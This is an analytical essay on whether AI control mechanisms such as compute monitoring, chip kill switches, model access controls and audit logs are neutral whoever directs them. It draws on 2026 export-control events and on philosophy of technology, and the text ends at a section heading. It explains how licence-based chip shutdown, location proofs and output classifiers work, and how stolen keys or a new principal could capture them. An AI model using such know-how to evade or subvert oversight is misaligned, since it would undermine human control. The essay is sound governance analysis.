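# Are AI Control Mechanisms Neutral Tools, Whoever Directs Them?

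## The four mechanisms and the parties that direct them

An AI control mechanism is a technical or administrative means of observing, restricting, stopping or recording the development or use of artificial intelligence. Governments and companies are building four main kinds. Compute monitoring tracks AI chips and the work they do, a kill switch shuts a system down, model access controls decide who may use a model, and an audit log records what a system did. Some party directs each mechanism, and that party can change when a regulator overrules a company, an election replaces a government, or a group of states takes over what one state built. Much of the dispute over whether to build these mechanisms is about what happens after such a change.

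In April 2026 Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, decided that a new model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that access would go instead to trusted users, who were eleven launch partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries were joining by 2 June, and each had to meet Anthropic's own security requirements.

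The US government then began to choose which organisations could have access. An export order of 12 June had led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5, the newer model meant for the same programme, and on 26 June a second letter allowed it back only for organisations listed in an annex. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to change the names "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) put the list at more than 100 companies and institutions. Anthropic described them as US organisations, whereas its own list had included organisations in many countries. Anthropic still did the technical work of restoring each user's access. If "neutral" means that a command has the same technical effect whoever gives it, then the party directing the tool changed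 but the tool did not. That definition doesn't take into account which organisations ended up with the model.

It can be hard even to tell who is choosing. On the same day, OpenAI, Anthropic's main US rival, released its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 companies, and Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each company. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) is vaguer, stating that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But Quartz (2026) describes a staff memo in which chief executive Sam Altman wrote that officials were approving access customer by customer.

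### What each mechanism does

Compute (computing power) monitoring means tracking where AI chips are, who uses them and how much computation they perform. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, argue that it is feasible because training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which nobody can acquire or run unnoticed. The cheapest form uses data centres' existing records. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 such mechanisms, notes that cloud providers already record chip-hours, chip types and power draw to bill customers. Other forms run partly on the chip. One measures how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and a trusted server and back. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Tavenner (2026),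 in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, lists this method, inspections and inventory software as ways to help the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, find smuggled chips. The cloud provider decides what its systems record, the chip's owner decides what runs on the chip, and a government can require either of them to report.

A kill switch is any retained ability to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system or the chips it runs on. Staff at a model provider can use ordinary software to stop the model from answering requests or to close accounts. On a chip, the switch would be a circuit. Ansari describes a design in which thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip each need a fresh cryptographic licence (a digitally signed permission) from time to time. When a block's allowance runs out, it halts the logic it guards and the chip stops working properly. In another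 scheme, an unlicensed chip falls back to 1 per cent of its performance. In either design, whoever holds the signing key can stop or slow the chip by not renewing its licence. Ansari rates hardware off-switches as still needing research and development, so for now the provider's switch is the one that matters.

A single device can provide both tracking and shutdown. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that new AI chips should have to prove their location in order to function. Such a chip would report its location to whoever checks the proofs, and would stop working if it could not prove it. A government that asked only for tracking would therefore also gain a means of shutdown.

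Model access controls are the rules and technical checks that decide who may use a model and which of its abilities they get. The model provider runs them, and they stand between the user and the model. OpenAI describes several layers for GPT-5.6. It trains the model to refuse certain requests, and programs called classifiers scan the output as the model writes and pause the answer while a larger model reviews a doubtful case. Suspicious activity can trigger a review of the whole account, and some customers get abilities that others do not. Since October 2026, Anthropic has sorted security professionals into three tiers of access. The provider's staff can approve a new user or loosen a classifier directly, but a government without access to the provider's systems has to go through the staff.

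An audit log records what a system did and who instructed it, so that someone can check later. Whoever runs the system usually keeps the log. A log doesn't stop anything by itself, and directing it involves only deciding what to record, how long to keep it, and who can read it. For example, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) mentions that the company required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, a public relative of Mythos 5, so that it could study attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

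### Owning, commanding and operating

The principal of a control mechanism is the party whose instructions it carries out. Identifying the principal takes more than finding the owner, because a party can own a mechanism, have legal authority over it or operate it. An owner holds title to the chip, the software or the records. Legal authority lets a party tell the owner what to do with them. An operator has the practical means to control the mechanism, such as a password, a signing key, trained staff or physical access to the power supply.

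A monitoring service announced by the chip designer NVIDIA shows how different parties can hold the three. A data centre that wants the service installs a small program, which streams readings on its chips' power use, temperature and workload to an online portal that NVIDIA hosts. Suppose the data centre is French. The French company owns the chips and decides whether the program runs, while NVIDIA operates the portal. A US court owns no chips and cannot log in to the portal, but it may have the authority to order NVIDIA, a US company, to hand over the readings. According to NVIDIA, the program can read data but cannot change how a chip is configured, so NVIDIA could not carry out a court order to stop a French chip through the service.

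Two bills in the US Congress deliberately divide these powers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Lieu introduced in July, would make large AI companies maintain the ability to stop their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order its use after a serious incident. The company would own and operate the switch, while the state would have authority over it. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some way to detect diversion to forbidden destinations. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Congress was still negotiating it in November as part of the annual defence bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which defends the bill, stresses that companies would control the verification process and would notify the government only after confirming a diversion. That describes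 who would operate the mechanism, but authority would lie with the Commerce Department, which Rehman notes would decide which kind of verification companies must use.

The same distinction clarifies NVIDIA's argument against hardware kill switches. People accept the "remote wipe" function on phones, but NVIDIA replies that this is optional software that the user controls. Its objection is to who controls the function as much as to the function itself. A remote wipe that only the manufacturer could trigger would raise different concerns, even if the code that erased the phone were identical.

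A mechanism can also have two principals at once, for different commands. After 26 June, the Commerce Department decided which organisations could have Mythos 5, while Anthropic still decided much else about how it ran the model. To say who controls a mechanism, one therefore often has to specify which command is meant.

### Companies, states and multistakeholder bodies

Companies face pressure to earn revenue, which can be intense. Anthropic had filed for a stock market flotation only weeks before the June order, with its latest valuation above $900 billion, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Revenue is not the only consideration, though. Anthropic imposed its 30-day retention rule even though it says the rule caused real problems with customers. Competition limits that kind of restraint. In June, Anthropic expected many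 other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. If so, a company that keeps a strict list gives up customers for a safety benefit that shrinks each month.

Contracts let a company bind its customers, including a state, as long as the customer wants the product enough. Wingrove and Metz write that Anthropic sought extra limits on military use of its models. Talks with the Pentagon broke down, and in March the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Liability lets a state bind a company by making some choices too expensive. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a company that defied an emergency shutdown order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

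A state can compel a company to follow an order it disagrees with. Anthropic said publicly that it disagreed with the June order, but complied at once. Laws, courts and voters restrain the state, but they all tend to act more slowly than an order does. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive struck down, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers under statute. Mythos 5 came back within two weeks, after talks between the company and officials. The kill switch bill includes real checks, but they would mostly take effect after the model had been shut down. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but its petition would not suspend the order. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count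 as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court, and the Secretary would have to report to Congress.

States also get what they want without issuing orders. In the spring the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. A court has very little to review in a request of that kind. Heim and colleagues warn that centralised control over compute invites companies to capture their regulators and gives officials more opportunities for corrupt or power-seeking behaviour.

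In a multistakeholder body, governments, companies, experts or civil society share decisions under agreed rules. Most of the candidates for directing AI control mechanisms are still proposals. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body joining private and public organisations might be the ideal home for work like Project Glasswing. Heim and colleagues discuss a "start switch" that would let a risky training run begin only if several parties signed. Ansari found no prototype, and nobody had settled who should choose the signatories or what should happen when one fails to answer.

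The charter of such a body sets out what it may order, and its voting rule determines who can block an order. In a body of five, any member has a veto if all must approve, but two can be outvoted if three votes are enough. A body that depends on yearly contributions will also hesitate to offend its largest contributor. The body would probably lack its own chips, models and engineers, so it would need its members to supply the facts and carry out its decisions. A company could therefore keep operating a mechanism long after it had given up authority over it.

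### How a mechanism gets a new principal

A legal order is the quickest route. The Commerce Department's June order was an is-informed letter, which tells one named company that it needs an export licence for specified items. An essay in the Harvard Law Review describes it as a secret letter, issued without warning, that in effect withdrew a technology worldwide. Ownership did not change, and no official logged in to Anthropic's systems.

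After a change of government, the office keeps its powers, but new people decide how to use them. So far, the clearest AI examples are of new governments abandoning a mechanism. A 2023 executive order required developers and cloud companies to report large amounts of compute, and Ansari records that the order was revoked in January 2025. That same month, the outgoing administration issued a rule extending export controls to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Mayer Brown notes that the Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule. A successor could as easily revive an unused power and use it more aggressively.

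A sale or bankruptcy can change who controls the mechanisms by changing who owns them. A buyer of the whole company gets its user accounts, signing keys and stored logs. In a bankruptcy, these may pass first to a trustee, whose duty is to the creditors. A public share offering, by contrast, can bring in thousands of new owners while leaving the same managers in control.

Intrusion transfers only the ability to operate a mechanism. A thief who steals a signing key gains no ownership or authority, but the chips will accept the signature, which is why NVIDIA calls kill switches and built-in backdoors single points of failure. Conquest can transfer the machines, and perhaps the staff and their passwords, without the ability to keep the machines running. If the chips in a captured data centre need regular licences from a key in another country, they may soon stop working, so the location of the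 keys would matter more than the location of the chips.

States could also create a new principal by treaty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a "Secure Chips Agreement" among the states that produce the latest AI chips. These states could require the chips to support location checks, control by several parties, and remote enforcement, in which a chip works only while it has a current signed certificate from a counterparty. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states will refuse to give one party that much leverage over them. Requiring several independent jurisdictions to agree before any chip is disabled might answer this objection, but Ansari found no detailed plan for such an arrangement.

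## What it means to call a tool neutral

The value-neutrality thesis is the claim that technical objects hold no values and that only their uses are good or bad. Most people know it from the slogan that guns don't kill people. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) collects other versions. Noam Chomsky reportedly compared technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull, and the mathematician Hannah Fry points out that GPS began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps to deliver pizzas. The same reasoning can be applied to AI chips. A state that won't let a foreign government hold the shutdown key to its chips is objecting to the keyholder. The engineer who designed the chip could reply that the chip itself isn't at issue, because its circuit does the same thing for any valid signature.

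### Pitt's argument

Academic philosophers of technology mostly reject the thesis, and few people have defended it at length. The main exception is Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, quotes Pitt's wording: "Technological artifacts do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values." An artefact here is a material object that people designed to perform a function, such as a bridge or a lock. A value, for Pitt, is somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which moves that person to act. Miller reconstructs the argument in three steps:

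1. If artefacts held values in more than a trivial sense, people could identify those values empirically from the artefacts.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. So artefacts either hold no values or hold them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt argues at most length that nobody can find the values in an object. Suppose a planner builds a road bridge low to keep buses out. The drawing gives the bridge's clearance and the depth of its roadbed, but nothing on it marks the first as prejudice and the second as engineering. We can measure the finished bridge's height and weight, but Pitt doubts that we can observe its values, and asks what colour they are. People also see different things in the same object. The president of Virginia Tech may see prestige in the football stadium, while a player sees a route to a professional career.

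Pitt concedes that technology reflects values, but only in a sense he calls trivial. Engineers choosing between an established way of casting a concrete ceiling and a cheaper new one have to decide how much evidence of safety is enough, which means weighing safety against cost. The ceiling they build reflects that decision, just as the cut-off at which an AI company's classifier blocks a request reflects a similar one. But Pitt argues that all human decisions involve values in this way, so it tells us nothing special about technology.

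Pitt (2004), in *Ethical Colonialism*, argues that values belong to the people who decide how to make and use things. Pitt's example is the contraceptive pill, which other philosophers had cited as an artefact with norms built in because it gave women control over childbearing. By Pitt's account, a Catholic researcher developed the pill to help women who were struggling to conceive have more children, by regularising their cycles. Most users have taken it because they wanted fewer children. If the pill carried its maker's norms, they would be the opposite of the ones those philosophers found in it.

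### Where Miller and Heyndels disagree

Miller attacks both premises. Miller argues that values need not be identifiable, using the example of a blind woman who collects memorabilia of great archers. She could not recognise a great archer, but the archer would still be excellent. Miller adds that built-in values often work best when nobody notices them. For example, high bars between the seats of a city bench stop homeless people from lying down, and most passers-by do not think about them.

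Miller then argues that people can find values in artefacts. Designers sometimes state them in the design documents. A danger sign needs a certain shape and a reflective surface to keep drivers safe, so its physical features serve a value. For harder cases, Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it performs a value-laden function, that function needs certain physical features, and those features have no other reasonable justification. A circuit that halts a chip when its licence expires would meet the last two conditions, since it contributes nothing to the chip's calculations. It is still disputed whether the power to halt someone else's chip is a value-laden function.

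Heyndels agrees that technology can hold values but thinks Miller's attack fails. The blind admirer might recognise a great archer from the archer's talk or the steadiness of the draw. Even if she could not, somebody else could, and that is enough for Pitt's argument. Similarly, it takes a programmer to discover from Twitter's code whether the site boosts its owner's posts, so a value can be hard to notice but still noticeable. Pitt can also agree that only a legible, reflective danger sign conveys the warning and still insist that the warning makes no difference to the metal.

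Heyndels' own objection is that describing an artefact as an artefact requires mentioning its function, which Pitt leaves out. A hammer can be a bad hammer and a car can malfunction, but a list of their weights and dimensions doesn't capture this. Historians routinely identify functions empirically from archives, and sociologists from how a group uses an object. Some functions, such as keeping homeless people off a bench, are open to moral approval or condemnation. On Heyndels' view, a historian who establishes that a bench has this function has identified a value in it.

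Heyndels disputes Pitt's premise that nobody can identify values from artefacts. Heyndels neither challenges nor defends the other premise, since the argument fails if this one is false. The weak point in Heyndels' case is the move from function to value. Pitt could accept that a historian can find out why a city bought its benches, but answer that the historian learned it from minutes and letters, which are evidence about the council. Heyndels comes close to conceding this by writing that the values in artefacts derive from human intentions or from culpable ignorance. The two sides then agree about nearly every fact and differ over whether the council's purpose counts as a property of the bench.

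Miller gives a reason to think the dispute is about more than wording. Artefacts last, and changing them can be very expensive. The builders of the New York subway could have made it accessible to disabled people fairly easily, but doing so now would mean digging up much of the system. A bench with bars keeps people from lying down even after the council has changed its mind, when perhaps nobody endorses that effect. Miller also thinks that whether tools are neutral affects what people may build. If they are neutral, an engineer has to weigh an object's possible good uses against its bad ones. If they are not, there may be objects that nobody should build even in an emergency. Each side accuses the other of supplying an excuse: Pitt says that people who find values in machines can blame the machines, and Miller replies that arms dealers use neutrality to deny responsibility for what their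 weapons do.

Two features of Heyndels' account limit what it can show about control mechanisms. Heyndels takes the neutrality thesis in a strong form, on which artefacts can never embody values, so a single possible counterexample refutes it. Refuting it doesn't show that any particular tool embodies values, so a critic of kill switches would still have to show that they do. Heyndels also holds that an artefact's values can change when most of its later uses differ morally from its original purpose. Suppose one government builds a monitoring system to catch smugglers and the next uses it mainly to follow critics. On this account, the system's value changes only once following critics has become its usual use. Because that judgement depends on how the system has been used, it gives little help to someone deciding whether to build it.

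### Power in the design

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1986) is concerned with power more than with moral value. He defines politics as arrangements of power and authority among people, and argues that artefacts can have politics in two ways. One is that a device's design can settle a dispute within a community. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II, who owned a harvesting-machine factory in Chicago, spent an estimated $500,000 on new moulding machines. They made worse castings at a higher cost, but unskilled men could run them, and McCormick was fighting a union of skilled moulders. Within three years the machines had helped destroy the union, and the factory stopped using them.

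Pitt could attribute the politics in that case entirely to McCormick, but the mechanical tomato harvester is a harder case because nobody seems to have intended its political effects. Researchers at the University of California developed it to pick a field in one pass. Each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could justify. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner cites two people who studied the case and concluded that the inventors had no wish to concentrate the industry, but the machine's price and size still favoured large farms over small ones.

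Historians have challenged Winner's most famous example. Robert Moses directed much of New York's road and park building from the 1920s to the 1970s. According to Winner, Moses specified about 200 low overpasses on Long Island's parkways, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, so that twelve-foot buses could not pass. This limited poor and black New Yorkers' access to Jones Beach, Moses' showpiece public park, because they normally travelled by public transport. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses.

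In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the sociologist Bernward Joerges found that Caro's evidence for the motive consisted of two interviews, one conducted almost half a century after the events. Parkways across the United States excluded buses and lorries anyway, with one apparent exception near Washington. Black families could reach the Long Island beaches by other routes, and Moses wrote in 1951 that an 80-cent fare was keeping many low-income families away. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that disputes the story, adds that a bus company published a timetable for daily services to Jones Beach in 1937.

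Later measurements restored some support for the story. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* recounts that the planning historian Thomas Campanella compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses' Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time and found Moses' substantially lower. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives the average eastbound height as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet. The bridges were unusually low, but their height alone cannot show why Moses wanted them that way.

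The claim about the structure still holds, because a twelve-foot bus cannot pass under a nine-foot bridge, whatever Moses intended. Joerges repeats a report that buses which tried it were torn open. But while a rule banned buses from the parkways, the bridges added little to the exclusion. They would matter more if a later government lifted the ban, because rebuilding the bridges would be harder than changing the rule. In *Scams Cannot be Busted*, a reply to critics, Joerges (1999) says that the accuracy of the story was never the main issue. Joerges doubts Winner's claim for any artefact, and would look for the power of things in the words of those who speak for them. That approach works better for a stadium than for a bridge and a bus. Heyndels doesn't need the story to be true either, because even an invented case would refute the claim that artefacts can never hold values. Winner does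 need real cases, because Winner's own claim is about actual power, but the moulding machines and the harvester are real cases, so the argument doesn't depend on the bridges.

The other way an artefact can have politics is by requiring, or at least suiting, a certain form of authority. Winner's clearest case is the atom bomb, which is so lethal that any state that owns one, democratic or not, has to keep it under a strict chain of command. Solar power is a weaker case, because its advocates claim only that small, scattered panels suit local self-government. Winner also separates the authority needed inside a technical system from its effects on the society outside. A ship at sea may need one captain and an obedient crew, but its home port needn't be a dictatorship, and the same ship at the dock needs only a caretaker.

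Claims that a technology requires a certain kind of organisation are often too strong. *The Question of the Neutrality of Technology* (1996), a doctoral dissertation, concludes that they are false as a general rule, because workplace studies found that people had considerable freedom in how they organised themselves around the same equipment. Winner leaves the question open for factories and railways, noting that some cite worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as evidence of an alternative.

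Both of Winner's ideas apply to AI control mechanisms. A state that exports a chip and the buyer may disagree about whether the exporter keeps any say after the sale. If the chip needs a fresh licence to keep running and the exporter holds the signing key, the design settles the dispute in the exporter's favour, without any new law in the buyer's country. Small details can have a similar effect. Winner cites the historian David Noble, who compared two kinds of automated machine tool with similar electronics and found that the choice between them had crucial consequences for the struggle between managers and workers. For an audit log, a comparable detail is whether the people it describes can read it. Winner thinks designers have most freedom when a technology is new, before investment and habit fix their choices, and most AI chips do not yet have licence checks.

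The idea of required authority applies less closely to a kill switch. Someone has to guard the signing key, which requires some hierarchy and secrecy, but the circuit doesn't determine whether the guard is one official or a committee. The effects outside the system may be the greater worry. Winner cites Russell Ayres, who studied the legal consequences of using plutonium as a reactor fuel. Ayres expected that once theft became a real risk, the case for infringing people's rights to prevent it would seem compelling. Winner lists covert surveillance, wiretapping and informers among the likely measures. If a thief with one stolen key could stop thousands of chips, officials might call for similar measures against everyone who worked near the key.

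### A prison lock and a fire door

A knife can peel an orange or kill someone, and little in its design favours one use over the other. Miller discusses how the philosophers van de Poel and Kroes contrast the knife with the sea dike. A dike's function is to hold back floods, which is hard to separate from the value of safety. Like a dike, a control mechanism has a narrower purpose than a knife, because its builders meant it to let one party watch, stop or exclude another. This might suggest that such a mechanism cannot be neutral.

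Suppose the lock on a cell door turns only from the corridor. A democratic state uses it to hold a murderer after a fair trial. A dictator then seizes power and uses it to hold a journalist, until a revolution frees the journalist, who locks up the dictator. In each case the lock has the same function, which is to let the person in the corridor confine the person in the cell. Whether the confinement is just depends on who is inside and why. Pitt can therefore say that the lock has a function but no value. Still, someone who knew nothing about the regime could tell from the lock that it gave power to whoever was in the corridor.

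A fire door swings shut when the alarm sounds, holds back smoke and opens at a push from either side. It restricts people too, if only by slowing them down. But if a hospital sells the building to the secret police, the door will protect whoever is inside just as it did before. It closes without an order, and nobody can use it to keep anyone in. Like the dike, it is a good candidate for an artefact with a value built in. If the new owners then fit a bolt that a guard can work from the front desk, the door will still hold back smoke, but in a fire the lives of the people behind it will depend on the guard.

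Pitt can always class constraining people as a tool's function, so that purpose does not by itself defeat the value-neutrality thesis. But the thesis settles less than it seemed to, because someone could accept all of it and still want to know who can give the command and whether the people subject to it can override it. An inspector can answer both questions largely by examining the door, which is the kind of evidence Pitt asks for. Kill switches and model access controls usually give somebody a key or a password, so they are closer to the bolted door than to the one that opens at a push.

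### Three senses of "neutral"

Someone who calls a control mechanism neutral may be making any of three claims about how it works and whom it helps. None of these claims depends on whether artefacts have values.

- A mechanism is *neutral in operation* if the same command has the same technical effect whoever gives it.
- It is *neutral in effect* if adding it changes outcomes in the same way whoever directs it.
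- It is *neutral between parties* if it does not favour one kind of party over another, such as its holder over the people on whom the holder uses it.

Most software is neutral in operation, at least among people with valid credentials, but some devices are not. *Thinking about Technology and the Technology of 'Thinking about'*, a reply to Pitt, describes a gun with a two-part trigger that needs adult-sized hands, so a child usually can't fire it. A device can also work differently for different users by accident. Miller mentions an HP camera that tracked a white woman's face but not a black man's. If a control room used that camera to recognise its operators, the same order would work for one operator and not for another.

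A mechanism can operate neutrally and still have effects that are not neutral. Imagine that an AI company's audit log has a search function that lists every account that has asked about a chosen topic. It returns the same list to anyone with permission to run it. The company's security team searches for people asking how to attack a power grid, and closes a few accounts. A government that has taken over the log searches for people asking how to organise a strike, and arrests them. The search function made those people easier to find in both cases, so adding it prevented attacks under one principal and led to arrests under the other. David Morrow makes a related case against neutrality, based on how tools make actions easier or harder. Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025) assess his debate with Pitt in *The Ethics of Technology*.

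A tool can be neutral in effect and still change outcomes, as long as it changes them in the same way whoever owns it. A fire door without a bolt, for example, saves people from smoke under any owner.

Suppose a chip drops to 1 per cent of its speed without a fresh licence. This mechanism is neutral in operation if any valid signature renews the licence, whoever holds the key. If every government that might hold the key would withhold licences only from stolen chips, the mechanism would also be neutral in effect. But it would not be neutral between parties, because the keyholder could still slow the chip owner's machines at any time and the owner could do nothing comparable in return. The owner might give way in other disputes because of that advantage, even if the keyholder never abused it.

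A mechanism can also favour some of the people it is used on over others, whether or not the difference is justified. *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (Longo and Coeckelbergh, 2026) describes Jenny Davis's scale for how strongly an artefact pushes people towards or away from an action. On this scale, a low bridge "allows" small vehicles and "refuses" buses. Similarly, a model access control might allow an approved security researcher, discourage an independent one by requiring paperwork, and refuse anyone in a country under export restrictions.

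A mechanism can also be neutral between rivals without being neutral in effect. If two rival states could each switch off the other's chips, neither would have the advantage. But the effect would depend on who governed them, since two cautious governments might leave the switches alone, while two reckless ones might shut down each other's data centres in the first serious quarrel. An engineer can check neutrality in operation by sending the same command from two accounts. Judging neutrality in effect requires knowing what different principals would do with the mechanism and what they would have done without it.

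## Testing a mechanism by changing who directs it

Whether a mechanism is neutral in effect depends on four outcomes: what happens under each of two principals, with the mechanism and without it. Write O(m,p) for the outcome when principal p has mechanism m, and O(0,p) for the outcome when p has to manage without it. The mechanism's effect under p is the difference between them. It is neutral in effect between p and another principal, q, if the two differences are equal:

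O(m,p) − O(0,p) = O(m,q) − O(0,q)

The outcome can be anything people can count, such as wrongful arrests, stolen models or days of lost computing. Comparing O(m,p) with O(m,q) is not enough, because the two principals would probably act differently even without the mechanism. A harsh government arrests more critics than a careful one, so anyone who compared the two only after both had bought a surveillance tool would blame the tool for the whole gap.

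The table below gives invented figures for how many people two governments arrest each year for peaceful criticism. Mechanism A is a register of who owns AI chips. Mechanism B is a topic search of an AI company's audit log. Mechanism C is a log of police requests to AI companies, which judges read every week.

| Mechanism (invented figures) | Careful government, without → with | Harsh government, without → with | Effect under each | Neutral in effect? |
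|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: chip register | 10 → 12 | 100 → 102 | +2 and +2 | Yes |
| B: topic search | 10 → 12 | 100 → 120 | +2 and +20 | No |
| C: log read by judges | 10 → 10 | 100 → 10 | 0 and −90 | No |

With the chip register in place, the harsh government arrests 90 more people than the careful one, but it also did so before the register existed. The judges' log prevents 90 arrests under the harsh government and none under the careful one, so it isn't neutral. Comparing only the arrests made with the log in place would miss this, because both governments then arrest 10 people. The log is also the only one of the three mechanisms that reduces arrests, so failing the test doesn't make a mechanism bad.

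Medical researchers use the same arithmetic to test whether one drug works differently in patients who also take another. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the formula as p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, where p11 is the response rate among patients who get both drugs, p10 and p01 are the rates among those who get only one, and p00 is the rate among those who get neither. A result of zero means that neither drug alters the effect of the other. Replacing one drug with the mechanism and the other with the change of government gives the neutrality test with its terms rearranged. For the topic search, the result is 120 − 12 − 100 + 10, or 18 extra arrests that neither the tool nor the harsh government would have produced alone.

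The answer can depend on whether one compares differences or ratios. Judged by ratios, the topic search is neutral, because it raises arrests by a fifth under both governments, but the chip register is not, because it raises them by 20 per cent under one government and 2 per cent under the other. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) explain in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* that if two factors both influence an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other when measured as a difference, as a ratio, or both. The test here uses differences, because each extra arrest puts one more person in a cell, however many people the government was already arresting.

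O(0,p) also has to include the results of whatever the principal would do instead. A government without the topic search might pay informers, and the resulting arrests would count toward O(0,p). If informers worked nearly as well as the search, the search would have little effect.

### How a mechanism changes what is worth doing

Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, explains how a tool can change what people do without changing what they want. On this account, every invention makes some goal easier to reach, which can mean that it takes less money, time, discomfort or emotional strain. For example, Iris loves musicals but goes to her local theatre because New York is three hours away. When a fast train cuts the journey to one hour, she starts going to Broadway, although her tastes haven't changed and nobody has forced her.

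Morrow uses this model against a strict version of the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that an invention can do net harm only if its users act in ignorance or have vicious preferences, meaning ones that deserve condemnation in themselves. Industrial fishing is a counterexample. No crew wants to empty the sea, but better equipment makes it worthwhile for each to take more than its share. Once the others do, a crew that holds back loses income without saving the fish. Nuclear weapons created a similar problem for the great powers, and remote off-switches in exported chips might create another. Each chip-making state could want a switch for its own protection, even if all of them would be safer with none.

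One objection is that overfishing is selfish, so the crews are to blame after all. Morrow replies that morality doesn't require people to constantly sacrifice their own interests, especially when doing so would achieve almost nothing. The philosopher John Danaher is less sure in an essay published by IEET, a technology ethics think tank. He thinks a fisherman who knows he is helping to destroy the stock and carries on seems to deserve some blame. Danaher adds that lower costs can also improve behaviour, since cheap monitoring makes it easier to enforce an agreement on fishing quotas. Cheap monitoring would also make it easier to enforce an agreement to limit AI training.

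Many worries about control mechanisms are about principals whose motives are worse than a fisherman's. Morrow suggests extending the model to people who are tempted to do wrong but have some conscience, which acts as an extra cost. The economics of crime adds another cost, the expected penalty. In Becker's model (*Crime and Punishment*, 1974), people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Differences in benefits and costs can lead some people to offend even if their basic motivation is the same as everyone else's.

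Putting these ideas together in their simplest form, a principal uses a mechanism for some purpose when

b > c + qs

where b is the benefit to the principal, c is the cost of acting and s is the sanction if someone finds out. The letter q now stands for the chance of detection and no longer for a principal, so qs is the expected penalty.

Suppose an official wants a list of people who are planning a strike. The list is worth 5 to the official, and the expected penalty is 2. Without the topic search, agents would have to follow people and question their friends, at a cost of 8. The total of 10 is more than the list is worth, so the official does nothing. The search tool cuts the cost to 1 and the total to 3, so the official orders the list, even though the motive hasn't changed.

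The size of the effect depends on the official. With these costs, the tool changes the decision of anyone who values the list at between 3 and 10. An official who values it at 2 still won't seek it, and one who values it at 15 would have sent the agents anyway, though the tool may let that official watch more people for the same money. If scruples add 3 to the first official's costs, the total is 6 even with the tool, and the strikers are safe until someone less scrupulous takes over. The tool would then fail the neutrality test, since it would have no effect under one official and lead to arrests under the next.

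To deter the unscrupulous successor, the expected penalty would have to rise from 2 to more than 4. If the sanction is 20, the chance of detection has to rise from 10 per cent to above 20 per cent. Raising the sanction above 40 instead would have the same effect in this simple model, but Becker shows that offenders who like taking risks respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. Early studies of seven serious crimes in the United States found this pattern, though it may not hold for rulers. A government that controls the courts and the press can also reduce both its chance of detection and the sanction it faces. A change of principal can therefore bring in a worse motive and remove the penalty at the same time.

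Costs do sometimes fall as steeply as in this example. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated the cost to US federal agents of secretly tracking a car for 28 days. Using five agents in five cars would cost $184,800, while using a GPS device would cost $240, mostly for the agents' time in fitting and removing it. These figures exclude equipment and data analysis. The essay grew out of a Supreme Court case about GPS tracking, in which Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the greatest protections of privacy had once been "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Bankston and Soltani propose that constitutional limits on searches should apply to a new technique when it cuts the cost of surveillance at least tenfold. In the model's terms, applying those limits would restore some of the cost that the technology had removed.

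AI could remove limits on governments besides expense. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that police officers and soldiers can restrain a government by refusing orders, and that automation would weaken this check. An official who needs fifty agents to follow strikers must find fifty willing people, but with a search tool might need only one. Technology can also help a government's opponents. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) presents a game-theoretic model that includes both effects, and finds that new technology may still strengthen authoritarian control.

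### Blaming the motive or the tool

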